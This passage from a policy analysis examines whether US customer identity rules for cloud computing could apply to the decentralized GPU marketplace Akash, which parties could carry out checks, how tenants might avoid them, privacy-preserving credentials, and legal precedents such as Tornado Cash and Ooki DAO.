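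"A large amount" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it works on. An H100 working on 16-bit numbers scores about 16,000, so the limit is equivalent to:

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s

An Akash provider with one server of eight H100s would be at about 1 percent of that limit. If a Chinese company split a larger order among many small Akash providers, each would probably stay below the limit.

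### Why a small rental can matter

The training thresholds and the November rule both leave out customers who rent a few GPUs, but those customers can still do harm with a model that somebody else has trained. In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were using software originally built to test an organisation's defences. The agency attributed their low costs largely to the wide availability of this software, combined with "cheap, capable open models" or illegally resold access to commercial ones.

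An attacker who downloads an open model needs a machine to run it on, though the warning was not about Akash or rented GPUs. At Akash's advertised price, a server with eight H100s would cost $10.64 an hour, or about $255 a day, if one were available. Smaller models can run on a gaming card.

An identity check with no minimum rental size, as in Order 13984, could cover that rental. It might deter some attackers or help the police trace them. Others would run the model on their own computers, hack someone else's or buy access from a reseller that didn't check identities. The UK agency advised improving defences, since ordinary good security practice could prevent nearly every attack it had seen.

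## Who counts as the provider on a decentralized network

Amazon owns the machines in its cloud, sets the rules, takes the payment and can close the account. On Akash, different people do these jobs, and most of them could argue that checking customers is someone else's responsibility. Two blockchain trade groups made that argument to the Commerce Department in response to its 2024 proposal. The argument is convincing for validators but much weaker for people who rent out machines.

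### What the definitions cover

The Bureau of Industry and Security defines an IaaS product as any product or service, including free trials, that offers a consumer processing, storage, networks or other basic computing resources. The consumer must also be able to run software "that is not predefined". The definition covers a whole machine or part of a shared one. It excludes domain name registration because a registrar supplies no computing.

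A US IaaS provider is any US person who offers an IaaS product, wherever the machine is. A US company's foreign subsidiary doesn't count.

An account is a "formal business relationship" set up to provide IaaS, with a record of the transactions. A reseller holds an account to pass all or part of the service on to someone else. The proposal treats US resellers as IaaS providers.

Egan and Heim use a broader term, "compute provider", for companies that supply computing power for AI. The term doesn't depend on what counts as an account, and it easily covers an Akash provider.

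Applying any of these definitions to Akash is a matter of interpretation.

### The trade groups' arguments

The Blockchain Association (2024), which represents nearly 100 companies, asked Commerce to confirm that the rule would not apply to "blockchain participants", such as developers, validators and the operators of other computers that keep a blockchain running. Its argument has four steps:

1. An IaaS product lets customers run software of their choice. Participants run software that the protocol has already defined, such as the program that validates transactions. They may rent servers to do so, but that makes them customers of a cloud company.
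2. The checks apply to people who hold accounts. Validators and similar participants generally have no formal relationship with the blockchain's users.
3. Participants don't usually resell each other's services, so they aren't resellers.
4. Checking identities requires a central party that deals with customers. Participants don't know users' names and generally don't interact with them.

All four steps of the argument hold for an Akash validator, but the first fails for an Akash provider. Akash Network's *Console Onboarding Guide* invites tenants to enter the address of any container they like, and the provider runs it. The tenant controls only the container, while the machine's owner controls the operating system, but this probably wouldn't take the provider outside the definition, which includes "managed" products, where the seller handles part of the setup.

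It is harder to say whether a tenant has an account, but a lease probably counts as one. The lease records both wallet addresses and the price, so there is clearly a record of transactions. The relationship is less obviously "formal" when neither side knows the other's name and the rental may last an hour. But if anonymity alone meant there was no account, any cloud company could escape the rule by not asking for names.

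For Akash providers, who could ignore orders from tenants they haven't identified, the fourth step is an argument about cost.

The Blockchain Association also says that attackers have not generally used blockchains to launch cyberattacks. This doesn't help Akash providers either, because the tenant's software runs on an ordinary server. The association's privacy warning is more relevant, because anyone who learns which wallet belongs to a person can read that person's past and future transactions. An Akash provider would keep its customer records private, but anyone who stole them could match every name to a public history of rentals.

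The Digital Chamber, another trade group, comes closer to describing Akash. In its letter, the group refers to "decentralized IaaS providers", conceding that some blockchain businesses sell infrastructure. It says these providers may have no direct relationship with their customers and are often too small to afford the checks. It also correctly points out that programs running on a blockchain itself are limited by fees, speed and memory, but Akash uses its blockchain to arrange and pay for rentals, not to run the tenant's software.

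The Chamber asked Commerce to exclude "blockchain-based IaaS and decentralized, permissionless products that are not offering cloud-computing solutions". It isn't clear whether the last six words also apply to "blockchain-based IaaS". If they do, the rule would still cover Akash because it sells cloud computing; otherwise, Akash might be exempt.

The point about size holds for some Akash providers. According to Akash Network's *Akash Launches Early Access for Homenode, Bringing Decentralized Compute to Everyday Devices*, Homenode owners start their gaming computers from a USB stick that loads a locked-down operating system. Few of them could run a passport check. But data centres also sell on Akash, and a blanket exemption would cover them.

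Commerce's partial answer for small resellers was to let them adopt their supplier's customer identification program (CIP) by agreement. Extending that option to small Akash providers would let them share a CIP written by Overclock Labs or a specialist company.

### Who could do the checking

US Akash providers fit the definition best. Their bidding software could compare the tenant's wallet with a list of approved customers. Building the list is the hard part, especially for a provider with one machine.

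Foreign Akash providers mostly fall outside the proposal's definition of a US IaaS provider. A foreign company's servers in Ohio would count as a "US IaaS product" because they operate on US territory, but owning them would not by itself make the company a US IaaS provider. However, a foreign provider that rents servers from a US cloud company and lists them on Akash is a foreign reseller. If the US company noticed the reselling, it would have to make the reseller check tenants.

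In one of its several roles, Overclock Labs looks much like a reseller, because its web console signs leases on behalf of tenants who pay by card. These customers also have accounts in the everyday sense. Akash Network's *Getting Started* says that the $1 trial requires a credit card "for identity verification only", while the onboarding guide says that no card is needed to start. A full identity check would be a new step, but it could go on the console's existing sign-up page.

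Overclock Labs may also be an Akash provider. The onboarding guide recommends "Overclock providers" for their uptime, and Bacudo (2026), in *Akash launches forward market for future GPU capacity*, quotes the company's chief financial officer, Cheng Wang, as saying he signs GPU contracts "as both a buyer and a seller". If the company rents out its own machines, it is an IaaS provider in the ordinary sense.

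Homenode gives Overclock Labs further control. Its terms allow it to remove a device, close the owner's account and stop payouts without notice. Tenants reach these home computers through a regional cluster. If Overclock Labs runs the cluster, it is in a better position to check tenants than the person whose graphics card they are using.

Validators don't offer computing to tenants, so the definition doesn't fit them. They could refuse to record leases from unidentified wallets, but one validator acting alone would achieve little, because another could record the lease seconds later. In *An Invitation to Akash Validators Genesis 10*, Ly told the first ten validators that they would themselves face KYC and anti-money-laundering requirements as participants in a private sale. These checks were practical because the group was small and dealt with a company.

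Token holders don't sell computing either, but they could vote to require identity checks, just as they voted to move the token to Solana. A regulator would struggle to order them to, since it may know many of them only by wallet address. The marketplace's later move to Solana could give the regulator an easier target. Programs on Solana can have an "upgrade authority", a key that allows its holder to replace the code. If a company or small committee held the marketplace's key, it could add an identity check without a vote by thousands of token holders.

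If a lease counts as an account, a tenant who sublets a server would be a reseller. If the tenant were foreign, the US Akash provider would be responsible for a reseller it might not know about. But a tenant who runs a model and sells access to it is probably not a reseller, because the buyers send prompts to software they did not choose. AkashML, which offers open models on Akash's machines, works this way. The proposal would not require anyone to identify the people who use such a service.

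Any of these parties would leave a way around the check if it were the only one with a duty:

| Who has to check | How a tenant could avoid it |
|---|---|
| US Akash providers | Accept a bid from a foreign one |
| Foreign Akash providers | Accept a bid from a US one |
| Overclock Labs, through the Console | Rent through Console Air |
| Some validators | Wait for another validator to record the lease |
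| Token holders, through the protocol | Use a different marketplace |
| Tenants who re-rent | Rent directly from an Akash provider |

Console Air is a particularly easy way to avoid identity checks on the Console, because it reaches the same machines. Requiring both the Console and US Akash providers to identify customers would cover the most rentals for which existing law could plausibly hold someone responsible. A tenant could still use a wallet to rent a foreign machine.

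### Identity checks without showing a name

A specialist company could check a tenant's passport once and issue a digital credential tied to the tenant's wallet, so the tenant wouldn't need to send the passport to every Akash provider. Providers could then bid only on orders from wallets with a valid credential, much as tenants can already restrict their orders to machines that an auditor has approved. Alternatively, token holders could build the requirement into the protocol, so that no lease could begin without a credential. Solana already has a system for recording such credentials, the Solana Attestation Service.

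The Digital Chamber suggested using zero-knowledge proofs, which let a person prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. A tenant could prove that an approved company had checked their passport and that they were not on a sanctions list. The Akash provider would learn that both statements were true, but not the tenant's name.

These proofs could also help when one tenant uses several wallets. The tenant's software would combine a secret in the credential with the current month to produce a code that is the same for all the tenant's wallets but doesn't reveal who the tenant is. The marketplace could add up the GPU-hours under each code and refuse new leases above a limit. Because the code would change each month, the marketplace couldn't track a training run that lasted longer than a month, so a compute threshold for training would need a code that changed less often. That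 would also make a tenant's pattern of rentals easier to recognise.

The Chamber also suggested secure multi-party computation, in which several parties calculate a result without showing each other their data. Like private set intersection, it could help competing cloud companies but would do little on Akash until someone had collected names.

A proof that hides the tenant's name would not satisfy the 2024 proposal as written, which would require IaaS providers to collect and keep names and addresses. Commerce did ask whether digital identification or privacy-protecting technology could verify the same information, so it may have been open to changing this. Investigators would still need a way to find the tenant after an attack. The company that issued the credential could keep the name and disclose it under a court order, but then tenants would have to trust a central party with their data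 again.

A credential would not prove who is using the machine. A verified tenant could sell their wallet key or rent servers for someone else. Cloud customers can do the same with their accounts, but a cloud company can at least watch for a sudden change in how a customer logs in. On Akash, each machine's owner sees only part of the tenant's activity.

### How financial regulators handled the same problem

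Financial regulators faced a similar question when blockchain programs began to exchange and lend money without a bank. The Financial Action Task Force addressed it in October 2021 guidance. Under this guidance, the software isn't a regulated business, but people with "control or sufficient influence" over the service may be, even if the service appears decentralised. Signs of such control or influence include the power to change the service's rules, profit from its use and an ongoing relationship with its users. If nobody has enough control, a country can consider requiring a regulated business to take part.

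On Akash, that test would point to Overclock Labs as the provider for the Console and Homenode, and to each machine's owner as the provider for that machine. It would probably not cover ordinary validators. Large token holders are harder to classify because their influence depends on how many tokens they hold and how often they vote together. The test is more flexible than Commerce's definitions, but it leaves people less certain whether they have to comply.

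In August 2022, the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, a set of programs that mixes cryptocurrency from many users to hide where it came from. North Korean hackers had used it. In November 2024, a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The sanctions law covers property, and the court held that programs nobody could own, control or change were not property. The Treasury lifted the sanctions in March 2025.

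This ruling offers Akash little protection, even though Commerce's proposal relies on the same sanctions law. Graphics cards are plainly property, and token holders have repeatedly changed Akash's software.

A Dutch court convicted Alexey Pertsev, a developer of Tornado Cash, of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to five years and four months in prison. He appealed. In August 2025, a New York jury convicted another developer, Roman Storm, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of money laundering and sanctions evasion. Storm asked the judge to overturn the conviction.

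Storm's conviction shows that calling a service decentralised doesn't necessarily protect the people who build and run it. The case is less relevant to KYC, because before the trial prosecutors dropped the part of the charge about failing to register as a money transmitter and focused on whether he had knowingly helped to move criminal proceeds. The website's operators had blocked sanctioned wallets in 2022, but users could still reach the underlying programs directly. Akash users could likewise bypass customer checks if only the Console carried them out.

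Ooki DAO, a trading platform governed by its token holders, is a closer precedent for KYC. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission sued it partly because it had no customer identification programme. In June 2023, a federal court treated the group as an unincorporated association and ordered it to pay about $640,000. Nobody defended it in court, so the judge never heard the arguments that Akash's token holders might make.

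### A marketplace with certified participants

Akash itself plans to control who can join Akash Forwards, a market announced in November 2026 that will let buyers reserve GPUs at a fixed price for one or more future months. Bacudo reports that a pilot for "certified participants" will begin in the first quarter of 2027, with wider access expected in the second. Sellers' hardware must pass a verification process. Bacudo doesn't say what buyers must show, so certification could involve an identity check, a credit check or something else.

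Whoever certifies participants could also check their identities. An automated clearing system will stand between buyers and sellers and settle payments daily in US dollars, and its operator, if it has one, could be given the job instead. The contracts will cover sought-after chips, including H200s and eight-GPU systems with Nvidia's newer B300, so this market may attract larger customers than Akash has had.

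Buyers will be able to resell their contracts before delivery, so an identity check at the original auction could miss the company that ends up using the machines. Akash plans to match buyers with Akash providers shortly before each delivery month, and a check at that point would catch any change of buyer.
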